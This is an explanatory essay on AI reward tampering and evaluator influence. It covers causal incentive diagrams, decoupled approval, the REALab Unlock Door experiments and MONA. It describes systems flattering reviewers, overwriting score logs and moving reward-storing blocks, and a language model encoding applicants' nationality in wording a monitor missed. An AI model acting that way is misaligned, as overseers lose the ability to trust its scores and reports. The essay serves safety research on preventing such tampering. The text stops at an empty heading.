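# Removing an AI's incentive to influence its evaluators versus preventing the influence

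## Two different properties: no reward for influence, and no influence

Many AI systems learn from the judgement of an evaluator. Where nobody can write down a formula for good work, developers have a person, another model or an automatic mechanism assess what the system produces, then train the system on those assessments. Content recommenders learn this way from likes, and language models from the ratings of human raters, two examples from an essay by Ward, Everitt and colleagues on why people sometimes reward the wrong behaviour. But the evaluator is part of the same world as the system, so the system's actions can change the evaluator or the record of what the evaluator decided.

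A designer worried about an AI influencing its evaluator might aim for either of two properties. *No incentive* means that the system gains nothing by changing the evaluator, and *no influence* means that its actions do not change the evaluator at all. A design that removes the incentive may not protect the evaluator, though the two properties are easy to confuse.

Suppose an assistant writes reports for a company. A reviewer scores each report, and training makes reports like the high-scoring ones more likely. The assistant can raise its score by checking its facts and writing clearly, as the company hopes. Its score will also rise if its reports flatter the reviewer, or if months of agreeable conclusions make the reviewer less strict. And if the assistant has access to the computer that stores the scores, it can overwrite them. Overwriting is an example of *tampering*, which is influence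 that makes the recorded feedback differ from the feedback the evaluator gave or would have given.

Here, *influence* means any causal effect of the system's actions on the evaluator or on the recorded feedback, intended or not. The definition is deliberately broad enough to include the effect by which a better report earns a better mark. Without that effect, the system would have nothing to learn from. The difficulty is keeping it while removing the others.

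### Reading incentives from a causal graph

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) supplies a notation that can distinguish the two properties. A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of nodes and arrows, without loops, that represents a decision problem. A decision node stands for what the system chooses. A utility node stands for what training maximises, and no arrows leave it. All other variables are chance nodes (the paper calls them structure nodes). An arrow into a decision node marks information the system has when it chooses. Any other arrow means that the first node directly affects the second. The full model behind the diagram gives each chance or utility node a function that computes its value from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and some random noise. The decision node has no function until a *policy*, a rule that assigns actions to observations,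 supplies one. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility.

For the reviewer example, let $A$ be the assistant's action, $T$ the text of the report, $E$ the reviewer's general state (mood, standards, trust in the assistant), $L$ the log that holds the scores, and $S$ the recorded score, which is the utility node. Three routes lead from the action to the score:

$$A \to T \to S, \qquad A \to E \to S, \qquad A \to L \to S.$$

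Everitt and colleagues then define an *instrumental control incentive*. Informally, the system has one on a variable $X$ if it can change its score by acting on $X$. Formally, the incentive exists, given the observations $\mathbf{pa}$ available at the decision, if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}].$$

The right-hand side is the system's ordinary expected utility. The left-hand side is its expected utility when $X$ takes the value it would have had under some other action $d$, while everything else follows from the action the policy chose. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the same comparison in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, using two copies of the decision. One copy affects the world only through $X$, and the other affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy affects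 utility.

Suppose the assistant can write a plain report or a flattering one. By the reviewer's ordinary standards, the plain report deserves 6 points, and it doesn't change those standards. The flattering report deserves 5, but it puts the reviewer in a mood that adds 3 points. The optimal policy is therefore to flatter, which scores 8. If the reviewer instead read the flattering report in the mood the plain one would have produced, the score would be 5. Because this differs from 8, the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on the reviewer's state.

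An incentive can exist under the definition even when the optimal policy leaves the reviewer alone. Suppose the plain text deserves 9 points instead of 6. It now beats flattery by 9 to 8, so the optimal assistant writes plainly. But a plain report read by a flattered reviewer would have earned 12, so the two sides of the formula still differ. The incentive exists because the assistant can change its score by influencing the reviewer. Whether doing so is worth the points lost elsewhere is a separate question, and the answer can change with the point values.

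One can often settle the matter from the diagram alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through $X$. If there is no such path, then either the action does not affect $X$, or $X$ does not affect the utility. Swapping in the value of $X$ from another action then changes nothing, so the two sides of the formula are equal. If there is such a path, one can build a model in which the action is 0 or 1, every later node on the path copies the node before it, and all other variables are 0. The optimal action is 1, which yields a utility of 1. Swapping in the value $X$ would have had under action 0 lowers the utility to 0.

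All three intermediate variables in the reviewer's graph lie on such a path. The incentive on $T$ is harmless in itself, since training works by making the text matter to the score, but the incentives on $E$ and $L$ are unwanted. The path through $E$ is hard to avoid with a human evaluator because, as Ward and colleagues point out, a person must observe the system's behaviour before judging it. They add that the incentive exists even in a single-step interaction, although longer interactions strengthen it. Using a new reviewer for every report would therefore at most weaken the incentive. Giving the reviewer a second AI system as an adviser, to point out errors in the reports, would not remove it either. The adviser may well make deception harder, but the report would still affect the score through the reviewer, and now through the adviser too, so the assistant would acquire an incentive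 to deceive both.

A path in the graph shows only that an incentive is possible. Suppose every report the assistant could write raised the reviewer's mood by the same 3 points. The diagram might still include the arrow from $A$ to $E$, but there would be no incentive, because the choice between reports would make no difference to $E$. Carey (2024) notes in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows one. The criterion works well for ruling incentives out, but it doesn't measure how strong they are.

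The incentive formula concerns what an optimal policy could gain in the environment as it is, not the agent's psychology. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines a related concept, intention, for artificial agents. Intention has the same graphical criterion, but Carey observes that one assesses it in a model of what the agent believes. An assistant that has false beliefs about its reviewer, or otherwise falls short of the optimal policy, could therefore intend to influence the reviewer even where there is nothing to gain.

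### Which arrow to cut

The path through the reviewer consists of two arrows, $A \to E$ and $E \to S$. Removing either one breaks the path and removes the incentive. Whether the AI still influences the reviewer depends on which arrow the designer removes.

Everitt and colleagues work through the option of removing the arrow from the reviewer's state to the score, using the example of a content recommender that shows posts to a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the recommender has an incentive to shape those opinions, for example with posts that stir up strong emotions and make the user easier to predict. They propose rewarding the recommender instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. The recommender still serves content that suits the user, because that raises the predicted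 clicks, but changing the user's opinions no longer increases its reward.

The company could likewise train a model to predict the reviewer's marks before the assistant starts work, freeze that model, and train the assistant on the frozen model's marks from then on. The reviewer still reads the reports, because the job requires the information in them. With the original numbers, the plain report now earns 6 and the flattering one 5. Changing the reviewer's mood changes neither score, so there is no instrumental control incentive on $E$, and the optimal assistant writes the plain report.

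But the arrow $A \to E$ is still there. A plain report about a failing product may dishearten the reviewer, and a long series of reports that all measure success by revenue may lead the reviewer to do the same. These are *side effects*, influences that result from pursuing the objective but add nothing to the score, and the definition deliberately excludes them. Everitt and colleagues note that even if every optimal policy affects a variable in one particular way, there is no incentive as long as no utility depends on that variable. Carey later introduced a separate concept, the impact incentive, which covers effects of optimal behaviour whether or not they contribute to the score.

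Leaving the reviewer's mood out of the scoring formula is also not always enough to cut $E \to S$. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, warn that an incentive to influence a variable can arise indirectly when the variable interacts with the rest of the world. Suppose the reviewer also hands out the assignments and gives the easier ones to assistants they like. Easy assignments lead to good texts, and good texts get high scores, so there is a path from the reviewer's state to the score even though the formula never refers to that state.

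The frozen model can also fail in a way that is harder to notice. If the company trains it on marks that already include the 3 points for flattery, it will predict 8 for the flattering report, and the optimal assistant will flatter exactly as before. Everitt and colleagues foresee this problem in the recommender, where the model must predict what the user would click if earlier posts had not influenced them. They suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. That would not be quite enough for the reviewer, because even a single report can flatter.

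Carey gives a more general version of the difficulty, with thanks to Paul Christiano. In *Q-learning*, a common training method, a system learns to estimate the reward that will follow from each action in each situation, and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole learner as an agent that maximises reward, the graph has a path from its action through the next state of the environment to the reward, so the agent has an incentive to influence that state. If we treat only the component that picks the highest estimate as the agent, its utility is the estimate, no path runs through the next state, and any effect on that state counts as a side effect. The physical system behaves identically under both descriptions. Whether a design has removed an incentive therefore depends on the choice of graph, and before believing a claim that it has, one would want to know that the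 missing arrow corresponds to a real feature of how the scores are produced.

Other designs also aim to give the system no incentive to influence its evaluators. Everitt and colleagues include among these designs decoupled approval, which trains the system on approval of an action sampled independently of the one it took. Farquhar and colleagues propose path-specific objectives, which count only the effects of an action that do not pass through a chosen part of the world, such as the evaluator's state.

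The alternative is to cut $A \to E$. If nothing the assistant does reaches the reviewer, the assistant cannot influence the reviewer and, because the path is broken, has no incentive to. No influence is the stronger property, since removing the incentive does not by itself prevent influence. It is also much harder to achieve, because a reviewer has to see the assistant's work or its consequences to judge them. The company could leave the marking to a fixed program that the assistant cannot alter and let nobody see the reports, but it presumably wanted people to read them.

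### Four combinations

An assistant's incentive to influence its evaluator and its actual influence can each be present or absent. In the table, "evaluator" means anyone or anything the assistant might gain from changing.

| Incentive | Influence | A case from the example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | The reviewer's own marks train the assistant. Flattering reports soften the reviewer, and scores rise. |
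| Absent | Present | A frozen model supplies the marks. The reviewer still reads the reports and gradually adopts their way of framing problems. |
| Absent | Absent | A fixed program supplies the marks, no setting of it is open to change, and no person reads the reports. |
| Present, without the means to act on it | Absent | A program with an adjustable strictness setting supplies the marks. A lower setting would raise every score, but the assistant has no access to it. |

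The strictness setting does not meet the definition of an instrumental control incentive, which requires a path that starts from the system's action. The established term for it is *value of control*. A variable has value of control if the best attainable utility would rise if the system could decide how that variable behaves, whether or not its actual actions can affect it. Everitt et al.'s causal-perspective essay gives the example of a man deciding whether to water his lawn. He would gain from controlling the weather, but his sprinkler has no effect on it, so he has no instrumental control incentive over it.

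The distinction matters in practice because an assistant's access can change. Suppose a software update lets the assistant edit configuration files. The update adds the missing arrow to the causal diagram. The assistant already stood to gain from changing those files, and now that it can, it has an instrumental control incentive, even though its objective is the same. Until the update, the company was relying only on access control, not on anything in the assistant's training.

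An assistant can also have an instrumental control incentive in the strict sense and still leave the reviewer unchanged, as it did when the plain report earned 9 and the flattering one 8. Flattery would have added to its score, but the drop in the text's quality would have taken away more. A company that looked only at the assistant's behaviour would see nothing wrong. It might then be surprised when a difficult assignment lowered the plain report's score to 7 and the assistant began to flatter.

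Most of the problems in the following chapters arise when an AI has no incentive to influence its reviewer but changes the reviewer anyway. In these cases, the designer has done what the theory requires and the system meets the criterion.

### Why a designer might want only the weaker property

No influence is the stronger property, but much research has gone into the weaker one, partly because it is more feasible, as the arrow $A \to E$ showed. The weaker property also doesn't require anyone to specify what the reviewer should believe, because it only requires that the assistant have nothing to gain from changing the reviewer. Anyone who wants to protect the reviewer from bad influence has to say which influence is bad, and thus what the reviewer ought to believe, like and insist on. For example, a reviewer who learns from a report that a supplier is insolvent has changed their mind, but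 the company would want that change.

Farquhar and colleagues base their argument on the idea of a *delicate state*, a part of the world for which a reward is hard to specify and which is easy to harm by deliberate action. They list five reasons why specifying the reward may be hard, and most of them apply readily to the reviewer. First, there may be no defensible ranking of the possible states, or it may be unethical to build one into a machine, as with a person's political views. Second, there may be a ranking that the designers cannot be trusted to describe, such as exactly how strict a good reviewer should be. Third, the reward may be unenforceable because the state is itself the mechanism that gives the reward. A reviewer whom the assistant has won over with flattery is unlikely to mark it down for flattering. Fourth, the law may forbid the reward. For example, a system that deliberately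 moves the market price of an asset may be committing market manipulation. Fifth, a designer may decline to reward the state in order to keep roles separate, just as society asks judges to apply the law as it stands and leave the political consequences aside. If the company uses the reviewer's opinions to compare several assistants, it has good reason not to give any of them a stake in those opinions.

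Rewarding the assistant for having the right sort of reviewer would also put the reviewer's state back on a path to utility. The assistant would again have an instrumental control incentive on that state, this time to bring the reviewer to the approved condition and keep them there, and it might withhold the news about the supplier to do so. Ward and colleagues make the corresponding point that a recommender rewarded for keeping a user's preferences near a baseline may try to stop the user from developing new interests. A system that tries not to influence someone makes that person a target of its efforts, which a system that simply isn't trying to influence them does not do.

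However, removing the incentive makes the reviewer safe only if actions not aimed at the reviewer are unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition *stability*. They hypothesize that people's political beliefs may be relatively stable, since most people can think for themselves amid influences from many directions, but they describe proving stability as an open challenge. They also say that several earlier methods relied on the same assumption without acknowledging it.

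In other cases, a designer does know what state the evaluator should be in and wants to prevent any drift from it, whatever the cause. In Carey's example, content creators are making a recommender's users more politically extreme. The operators may want the recommender to actively resist this change, but a system that isn't rewarded for influencing its users' opinions has no reason to do so, which makes the weaker property the wrong goal for these operators.

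Removing the reward for influence still leaves four ways the reviewer can be harmed. Reports that the assistant writes only to get good marks can change the reviewer as a side effect. A persuasive but wrong report can win approval through its text alone, along the path $A \to T \to S$, which training requires. An assistant whose score does not depend on what happens to the reviewer will not spend effort protecting them, even when someone else is misleading them. Finally, a trained model can flatter or deceive its reviewers out of habits it acquired from other data or tasks, in training that the designer of this reward did not control.

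## Decoupled approval: scoring an action other than the one taken

Decoupled approval is a design that removes an incentive to tamper. Each time the assistant has to act, it draws two options independently from its current policy. It carries out the first, and the reviewer scores the second. Suppose the first option is to open the score log and add 5 points to whatever score comes in. Those points go to the second option. Because the two draws are independent, over many rounds the added points don't favor any option over another.

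*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a training method for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores. The method builds on the *approval-directed agents* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent takes the action its evaluator would rate most highly, instead of working out for itself which actions lead to some goal. Because the evaluator rates proposals, the agent can ask about an action it never takes. Uesato and colleagues added a rule that the agent draws the action it asks about from the same policy as the action it takes, but separately.

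### Feedback that the agent can corrupt

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has states, actions, a rule $f$ for how an action in one state leads to the next, and a reward for each step. It assumes that the reward the agent receives is the true one. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, drop that assumption. In their *corrupt feedback* version, the agent does two things at each time $t$: it takes an action $A_t$ and sends the evaluator a query $K_t$. The evaluator replies with the true feedback

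$$D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the current state and $\delta$ is a feedback rule that the designer chooses. Meanwhile the action moves the world to a new state $S_{t+1}$, and what reaches the agent is

$$\tilde D_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1}).$$

The corruption function $c$ represents any changes to the feedback before it reaches the agent. The agent influences $c$ through the new state. The model still includes a true reward, but the researchers use it only to judge the agent afterwards.

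The same function can represent a changed evaluator as well as an altered record. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a personal assistant learns from its user's ratings. The state of the world includes the user's mind, and the true reward is the user's satisfaction according to the preferences they would have had before any manipulation. If the assistant makes the user easier to please, $c$ is the difference between the user's new ratings and the ratings those earlier preferences would have produced.

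When the feedback is approval, a query is an action, and $\delta(s,k)$ rates action $k$ in state $s$. The rating already covers the action's expected consequences, so the agent should maximise only the immediate rating at each step, which is called *myopic optimisation*. The method relies on an evaluator who understands the environment well enough to foresee those consequences.

No method can learn under every possible $c$. If the corruption overwrites every score with the same number, for example, the scores carry no information. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume *additive query-independent corruption*:

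$$c(s,k,d) = d + c_s.$$

Corruption is assumed to add a fixed amount $c_s$ to the feedback in each state. This amount can depend on the action the agent took, since that determines the state, but not on the action being rated. A button that adds 5 to the next score satisfies this condition. So does flattery that puts the reviewer in a good mood, provided that the mood raises every score by the same 3 points. If the flattery instead makes the reviewer prefer flattering reports, the corruption depends on which report is being rated, and the condition fails. Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real settings, and give actions that inflate their own evaluation as an example that violates it.

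### Three ways of collecting approval

In ordinary approval training, the agent takes an action and the evaluator rates that same action. Under the additive assumption, training then favors the action with the highest value of

$$\delta(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[c_{S'} \mid s,a],$$

where $S'$ is the state that follows. The second term is the expected gain from tampering. Suppose the best honest action has a true rating $g$ points above that of some tampering action, and tampering raises the probability of reaching a state with corruption $L$ by an amount $D$. Tampering wins as soon as $L > g/D$. With a gap of 1 point and a corruption of 5, even an attempt that succeeds only one time in four is worth making.

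Myopic optimisation limits the damage because the agent gets no immediate reward for creating an opportunity to tamper later. It doesn't stop the agent from taking an opportunity that is already available.

A second arrangement also removes that temptation. The agent sends the evaluator a written description of a proposed action and acts only after the evaluator has scored it, so the action can't alter its own score. Earlier tampering might still distort the record, but the distortion adds equally to every proposal's score, and myopic training gives the earlier action no credit for it. Uesato and colleagues use this arrangement to build intuition but call it impractical, because the agent would have to wait for a person before every step.

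Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. The agent acts at once, and the evaluator can rate the separate query later. Tampering may well have happened by then, but whether it happened does not depend on which action the evaluator is rating.

### The algorithm and why the corruption cancels

The policy-gradient version of the method adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a policy $\pi_\theta$, which gives each action a probability in each state. It runs as follows:

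1. Start from some initial parameters $\theta$.
2. Observe the current state $s$.
3. Draw an action $a$ from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)$, then draw a query $k$ from the same distribution, independently of $a$.
4. Carry out $a$, which moves the world to $s'$, and receive the possibly corrupted approval $\tilde d = c(s', k, \delta(s,k))$.
5. Change the parameters to $\theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, and return to step 2.

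In the last step, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ is the direction of parameter change that makes the query $k$ more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. A high score makes the agent more likely to choose $k$ in future. The action $a$ affects the update only through the state it led to. If step 3 set $k = a$ instead of drawing twice, the procedure would be ordinary approval training.

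The proof takes the average of the update in a given state. By the additive assumption, $\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$, so the average splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)].$$

The first part is the update that uncorrupted approval would produce. In the second, $c_{s'}$ depends on $a$ and the gradient depends on $k$. Since the two draws are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, $\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}] \cdot \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)]$. The second factor is zero, because the probabilities of all the actions always sum to 1:

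$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(k \mid s)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The corruption term is therefore zero, however large the corruption is and however often the agent tampers. In ordinary approval training, the two factors can't be separated because $k$ and $a$ are the same action, so high values of $c_{s'}$ coincide with updates towards tampering.

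The argument requires the true ratings to be good, but the evaluator doesn't have to recognise tampering or mark it down. It concerns only the average direction of learning, which Uesato and colleagues call the *update incentive*. They distinguish this from the *convergence incentive*, which concerns the policy that training eventually reaches. For policy gradients, they prove that the average update never lowers expected approval when the policy is a mixture of two fixed policies. They can't prove that a neural network will reach the best policy, because it can get stuck at a worse one even with uncorrupted feedback.

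### A worked example

Suppose the agent can either work honestly, which has merit 1, or tamper, which has merit 0 and adds 5 to whatever score is recorded. Ordinary training gives work a score of 1 and tampering a score of 5, so the agent learns to tamper. Decoupled training produces four possible outcomes.

| Action taken | Action scored | Merit of the scored action | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
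| Work | Work | 1 | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 1 | 6 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 0 | 5 |

If the agent currently tampers with probability $p$, queries about work receive an average score of $1 + 5p$ and queries about tampering receive $5p$, so work leads by 1 point at every $p$. For an agent that tampers 90% of the time, the averages are 5.5 for work and 4.5 for tampering, and the expected update still favors work.

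The corrupted scores still reach the learner and make learning noisier. Take $p = 1/2$ and a policy with a single parameter that raises the probability of tampering. The four rows of the table, in order, contribute pushes of $-0.5$, $0$, $-3$ and $+2.5$ to that parameter. The average is $-0.25$, the same as without corruption, but the last row pushes the agent towards tampering ten times as hard as the average pushes it away. The standard deviation of the push is about 1.95, against 0.25 with clean scores, so the learner would need roughly sixty times as many scores to estimate the right direction equally well. Practical algorithms subtract a typical score before each update, which reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it.

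The example depends on tampering adding to the score. If tampering instead overwrote the score with a 5, queries about work would average $1 + 4p$ and queries about tampering would average $5p$. Work would still lead by $1 - p$, but the lead would shrink as tampering became more common, and an agent that always tampered would learn nothing.

Tampering still raises the recorded scores under decoupled approval. Averaged over all queries, the recorded score is $(1-p)(1+5p) + p \cdot 5p = 1 + 4p$, so an agent that always tampers records 5 points a step and one that always works records 1. But the update rule credits each score only to the query, so it doesn't push the policy towards these higher scores. This illustrates Carey's point about Q-learning, that whether an incentive exists depends on which part of the system one treats as the agent. A developer who trained several agents this way and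 kept the one with the highest average recorded score would be selecting for tampering.

### A hidden link between action and query

The action taken and the action queried are drawn independently at each step, but both come from the agent's current policy, which changes during training. Uesato and colleagues found that this link can bring tampering back in the Q-learning version of their method, which moves the value estimate for the queried action towards the score it receives.

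An example with two actions shows the problem. The good action has a true approval of 1, while the bad one has a true approval of 0 but leads to a state that adds 10 to the score. While the bad action has the higher estimate, the agent mostly takes it and mostly asks about it, so its estimate moves towards 10. When the good action's estimate becomes higher, the agent mostly takes and asks about that one, the corruption stops, and the estimate drops towards 1. The agent then switches back. Each action's estimate therefore depends on both its true approval and how often the score was corrupted when the agent asked about it.

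The remedy is an *importance-sampling correction*, which divides the size of each update by the probability of the query. Unlikely queries then produce larger updates, so the estimates move at the same average rate whichever action the policy currently prefers. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with this correction and finitely many states and actions, the differences between estimates converge to the differences in true approval. They ran each version a hundred times from random starting estimates. The corrected method preferred the good action on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs. Only 15 runs reached that level without the correction, and none did under ordinary approval training.

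### The Unlock Door experiment

REALab, the platform that Kumar and colleagues built, simulates a 3D world in which the agent can physically tamper with its rewards. Ordinary simulators deliver rewards through a channel the agent can't alter. REALab stores each score as the distance between two blocks in the same room as the agent, so the agent can change the score by pushing, carrying or throwing them. Moving the offset block corrupts only the next reading, because the system repositions that block whenever it writes a new score. Moving the base block corrupts every later reading.

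Uesato and colleagues tested their agents mainly on a task called Unlock Door. Small apples worth 1 point each lie around a large room. The agent can stand on a sensor to unlock a door to another room, which holds a large apple worth 10 points. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples before taking it.

The evaluator was a neural network taken from a separate agent that had already learned the task from the true rewards, through a channel it could not corrupt. The network rated each queried action by its estimated long-term value, minus the average over all available actions. The rating included no explicit penalty for tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the score the agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.0.

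| Training | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL on rewards stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent largely ignored the apples and carried the blocks around, which earned it far more reward. The agents with ordinary approval mostly did the task, but tampered when their route to the apples happened to pass close to a block. That is how a myopic agent should behave in theory.

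Much of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling. Among the Q-learning agents, switching from rewards to myopically optimised approval coincided with a fall in the tampering rate from 78% to 26%, and decoupling accounted for the further fall to 12%. Removing the importance-sampling correction raised the rate to 19%. Even with the correction, the decoupled agent tampered more often than the one trained on true rewards. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the correction may work less well when a neural network estimates the values, though they don't rule out other causes.

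The results are averages over only two training runs per method, measured on 5,000 test episodes. Tampering rates differed between runs by less than 3%, except for standard RL, where three runs varied by 20%. The gap between 18% and 6% is therefore unlikely to be due to variation between runs, but it comes from one task. On a second task, Seek-Avoid, where the researchers had trained the evaluator to avoid tampering, ordinary and decoupled policy-gradient agents both tampered in 1% of episodes.

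In a separate test without neural networks, Uesato and colleagues generated a thousand small random problems with corruption larger than the rewards. Decoupled policy gradients earned at least 80% of the evaluator's own return in all of them, while ordinary approval did so in only 35%. These problems were more varied than the apple rooms, but their corruption fitted the additive assumption. The researchers say the REALab tasks do not fit it, so the low tampering rates there go somewhat beyond what the proof guarantees.

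### The 6% that remained

The last row of the table shows most clearly that removing an agent's incentive to influence its score does not necessarily prevent the influence. The agent in that row learned from true rewards that no block could alter, so it had nothing to gain by disturbing the blocks. It still shifted the stored score by more than 10 points in 6% of episodes.

Kumar and colleagues anticipated that an agent with no incentive to tamper could still corrupt its feedback, either through random exploratory moves or because the environment disturbs the feedback mechanism by default. They therefore recommend comparing any agent with a baseline, and they acknowledge that they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to maintain the mechanism. By this standard, the decoupled policy-gradient agent did as well as an agent can do merely by having no incentive to tamper.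 Two agents that learned by imitating a demonstrator, again through a secure channel, had a similar rate of 8%.

The matching figures give a rough measure of how much influence remains in this room when the incentive is gone, though they don't show that every disturbance was an accident in both cases, since Uesato and colleagues do not trace the episodes one by one. Most of the contact was unnecessary for collecting apples, but the original training gave the agent no reason to avoid it. When the researchers added a penalty for detected tampering to the agent with the secure channel, its rate fell to 2% and its return barely changed, from 14.8 to 14.4.

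### The cost of judging actions nobody took

In ordinary approval training, an evaluator can watch what happens and then rate it, but with decoupling the evaluator often has to rate an action that was never taken. Suppose the assistant emails a supplier and the evaluator is asked whether it should have telephoned instead. The evaluator must imagine the call, guess the supplier's answer and judge where it would have led. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this may make approval harder to give. Their experiments avoided the difficulty because the evaluator was a network that could rate any action instantly.

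The amount of feedback is also a problem, because the approval agents trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier methods that learned an Atari bowling game and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so approval doesn't have to require that much. Those results don't show how much extra feedback decoupling would need to average out its noise.

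The simulated evaluator rated each action as though the agent would behave optimally afterwards. Uesato and colleagues note that approval should ideally reflect what the agent would actually do next. For example, opening negotiations with a supplier may be the right step for a skilled negotiator but a poor one for an assistant that will mishandle the emails that follow. A human reviewer would therefore have to change their ratings as the assistant improved, which people may find an unnatural way to supervise.

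Asking about larger units of action can make the evaluator's job easier. A person can more easily judge whether a robot should go to the kitchen than whether it should increase the current to one of its motors. But a single high-level action can set off a long sequence of smaller ones that may include tampering. Myopic optimisation offers little protection against this, since the whole sequence counts as one step. Decoupling is then more useful, but the evaluator also has more to imagine.

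### Later work on approval

A literature search found no test of decoupled approval from 2025 or 2026, so the direct evidence for it is still the 2020 experiments. The closest later work is *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". This method trains each step on its immediate reward plus an evaluator's estimate of how useful the step will be later. Unlike decoupled approval, it does not draw a separate action for the evaluator to score. Using the causal definition of incentives, the researchers prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source of the current approval, for instance by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. Decoupling targets one form of this incentive, in which the action changes the score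 whatever the evaluator is rating.

One MONA experiment bears on how an evaluator might judge actions whose consequences are hard to imagine. A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant based on the rewritten text. The researchers arranged the data so that decisions based on nationality would score best. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode the nationality in its wording in a way that a monitor didn't catch. It didn't learn to do this under MONA, where another language model rated the rewrites.

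The researchers then replaced that rating with a simulated outcome. A frozen model made the loan decision from each rewrite, and the result of the decision became the approval. They describe this arrangement as conceptually related to decoupled approval. The hidden signals returned when the model learned to describe applicants of some nationalities in a more negative tone, and the frozen model responded to that tone.

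The score still went to the rewrite the model had actually produced, so this did not test decoupling. It does suggest a risk in using simulations to rate actions nobody took. An evaluator who finds such actions hard to rate might simulate each one and rate the result, but the agent can then learn to exploit the simulation. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer in advance, not on its observed consequences.

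Later research has shifted to where the approval comes from. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) uses a small grid world in which an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice. It compares exact, noisy and deliberately wrong approval with approval from classifiers that learn to predict whether behavior is intended or a hack. None of these methods draws the action submitted for approval separately from the action taken.

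## Influence as an unpenalised side effect

Decoupled approval removes the reward for tampering by scoring a different action from the one the assistant took. A *path-specific objective* scores the action the assistant took, but gives each report the mark it would have received from a reviewer it had not affected. Flattery may still please the real reviewer, but it does not raise the mark, which comes from a model of the reviewer in the mood an ordinary report would have produced.

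Farquhar and colleagues proposed these objectives for delicate states in general, not only for evaluators. Such an objective gives the assistant no incentive to change its reviewer, but it also doesn't penalise the assistant for changing the reviewer while pursuing something else.

### Scoring an action against a default

We can divide the world at each time $t$ into the delicate state $Z_t$ and everything else, $S_t$, which Farquhar and colleagues call the robust state. In the company's case, $Z_t$ is the reviewer's mood and standards, while $S_t$ includes the text of the report and the project it describes. Each part can affect the other, and both can affect the reward.

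To score a candidate action $a$, the designer picks a default action $\bar a$, such as sending a plain summary. The score is the total reward that would follow if the assistant took action $a$ but the delicate state developed as it would have after $\bar a$:

$$U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy the agent expects to follow at later steps, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the course the delicate state would take after the default. The full definition also subtracts the reward the default would have earned, but that amount is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest.

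With the plain report as the default, the flattering report from the first example loses its 3-point mood bonus and scores 5, while the plain report scores 6. The score calculated this way appears on the left-hand side of the definition of an instrumental control incentive, and a path-specific objective trains the agent on it.

In the causal diagram, this means removing the arrows into the delicate state from both the agent's actions and the robust state, at the present step and all later ones. Removing only the arrows from actions would leave an indirect path through the robust state. For example, a report might lead the sales team to celebrate, and the celebration might cheer up the reviewer. With both sets of arrows removed, no path leads from the action through the delicate state to the reward, so there is no instrumental control incentive on that state. The arrows out of the delicate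 state remain, so if the reviewer has had a bad week for other reasons, the assistant can take that into account.

The arrows are missing only from the model that computes the score. The real reviewer still reads the report, and it affects them as much as before. Farquhar and colleagues note that the resulting policy may still systematically affect the delicate state as a side effect of pursuing another objective.

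The designer also has to estimate the score, because it depends on a combination of events that never occurs. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't provide this estimate. Suppose today's text affects both tomorrow's mark and the reviewer's standards next week. The designer has to combine the mark produced by the new text with the standards produced by the default text, but no real reviewer can mark one text while their standards develop as if they had read only the other. A simulator can run both versions with the same random events and combine the results. For real recommenders, Carey points to research showing that, under certain assumptions, one can infer a user's hidden opinions from gradual shifts in their behaviour, then use those opinions to infer what they would have clicked.

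### Choosing the default

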